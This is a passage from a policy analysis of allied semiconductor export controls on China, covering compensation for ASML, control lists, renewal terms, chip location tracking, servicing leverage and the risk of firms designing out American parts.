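A purchase guarantee would be cheaper than a fixed yearly payment. The United States and its allies could promise to buy tools from ASML in any year when its orders from the rest of the world fell below an agreed level. If that happened one year in five and cost $2.5 billion each time, the average cost would be $0.5 billion a year. The guarantee would also pay out during the slumps that strain the coalition most. But the allies would need factories to put the tools in. If ASML got a quarter of the tool spending on a $15 billion factory, they would need about three extra factories to replace the $9 billion of sales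 that the MATCH Act puts at risk.

Shared research funding would address the Dutch worry that lower sales will leave ASML less to spend on staying ahead. The Dutch government already pays to keep the company happy. In 2024, it announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around Eindhoven, after ASML had suggested that it might expand abroad. Joint research is also easier to defend to voters than paying ASML not to sell. But the funding doesn't replace lost profit, and nobody can take the results back from ASML if Dutch policy changes.

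Offering market access costs the American treasury little, and Washington has already traded it for export controls. According to Just Security, Taiwan got better trading terms in return for aligning its rules with American ones. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, so this is weak evidence that other countries would accept a similar deal. The same bargain would be awkward with the Netherlands, because the EU negotiates trade agreements for all 27 members while each member decides its own export controls. Washington would have to cut tariffs for the whole EU to get a change in Dutch export controls.

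Preferred access to American AI is another possible reward. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes a bill that would help trusted partners buy American chips, software and infrastructure together. This would matter to countries that struggle to get enough chips, but not much to those that expect to get them anyway.

### Which items to control

Just Security calls for broad controls that would eventually include chemicals and other materials. Such controls could also cover the foreign parts that Chinese toolmakers still need. In March 2024, American officials reportedly asked Germany to stop the optics maker Zeiss from supplying China, and Germany was reluctant.

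A long list of controlled items is harder to sustain politically, because each new item gives another firm a reason to lobby against the controls. CoCom's history suggests that members will defend a few clearly strategic items for decades and gradually give up the rest. Controlling something that China can soon make itself uses up goodwill and denies China very little.

The list shouldn't be too short either. China needs lithography, etching and deposition tools to make an advanced chip, so denying it any one of them could be enough to stop it. Suppose three such controls each have an independent 5% chance of failing every year. A single control has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, but the chance that at least one of the three lasts that long is 94%. If a much longer list annoyed the allies enough to raise the yearly risk to 8% for each of the three, that 94% would fall to 82%.

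The best list would therefore contain a few items that are very hard to replace and come from different countries. The calculation is too optimistic because a quarrel with Washington could end several controls at once, and because each control has to be tight enough to work alone, which the EUV ban was not.

### How long the rules should run

The advantage of an open-ended rule is that nobody has to renew it. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing, a one-year rule has only a 39% chance of lasting ten years, because it needs nine renewals. A five-year rule needs only one, so its chance is 90%. Governments might hesitate more before committing for another five years, but even if the chance of refusal were 30%, the five-year rule would still have a 70% chance of lasting ten years.

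Fixed terms make it easier for a reluctant government to join, since it risks less. They would suit a new and disputed control, such as a ban on servicing, better than one that allies already accept. The EU's move from six-month to yearly renewals shows that a coalition can start with short terms and lengthen them later.

Regular reviews can keep an open-ended rule up to date without putting the whole rule at risk. The MATCH Act as introduced in the U.S. Congress would have had American agencies identify chokepoint tools every year, with no end date. A June 2026 version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, limited the yearly reviews to five years. The controls could continue after the reviews ended, but the list of tools would soon be out of date. In another House Rules Committee amendment, Representative Stanton of Arizona proposed a report on how well the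 chip controls work. The report could help persuade allies who doubt that their sacrifice achieves anything, but it could also confirm their doubts.

Allies could also promise to give a year's notice before dropping a control. This would give the others time to offer the government a better deal, though it wouldn't stop a determined one.

### Hardware that makes enforcement easier

Location checks address smuggling. If a check places a chip sold to Malaysia in Shanghai, investigators know which sale to examine and don't have to audit every buyer. Supporters of the Chip Security Act also present its tracking requirement as a benefit for allies. The bill's text suggests that better detection could let partners receive larger shipments with less paperwork, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

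The US government can order Nvidia to build the checks into its chips, because Nvidia is an American company. The government still needs other countries' help when a chip goes missing, since American agents can't search a Malaysian data centre on their own authority. It would also need the agreement of any other country whose firms made comparable chips, because buyers who disliked tracking would buy from those firms instead.

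Chipmaking machines are easier to police because they need regular service from their maker. In 2024, ASML reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A government could license service one year at a time, so that a buyer who broke the conditions would lose support. That would be much cheaper than tracking every chip the machines produce, but the Dutch government would have to impose the condition and ASML would have to carry it out. The leverage also fades as Chinese engineers learn to maintain the machines and local firms copy the parts. A full ban on service would end it, because there would be no support left to withdraw.

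### Whether pressure drives out American parts

American export rules have pushed a foreign firm to design out American parts before. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites meant to contain no controlled American parts, which China could then launch. It gave up the product line in 2013, after American officials found that some of the parts were controlled. American suppliers lost business in the meantime, but the attempt also showed how hard it is to remove every American component.

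Chipmaking tools would be even harder to free from American control. Under the American rule of December 2024, a single chip of American origin puts a tool under American control, and a chip counts as American if American machines helped make it. Allen and Goldston conclude that this covers effectively every chip in the world. ASML would also have to replace or relocate its light-source business in California, which it is unlikely to do within the two to four years that keeping a lead requires. Over ten years or more, it might choose European or Japanese parts whenever it redesigned a machine, which would make American pressure less effective.

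In April 2026, China gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there to comply with foreign extraterritorial rules that it considers unjustified, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying an American order. Just Security argues that matching national controls would remove this conflict, because ASML would be following Dutch law. But these controls would not protect the Netherlands from other retaliation, such as China's 2023 restrictions on chip metals.

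American pressure may also lead European governments to act together. The Dutch are asking other EU members for support, and ten Dutch lawmakers want the European Commission to publicly reject the MATCH Act's extraterritorial provisions, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors* describes a scenario in which a new EU body decides on all chip technology exports to China and then faces an American attempt to ban servicing in late 2028. Washington and Beijing would find such a body harder to coerce than the Dutch government. But each new control might then depend on countries that have no chip toolmakers and have much other trade with China.
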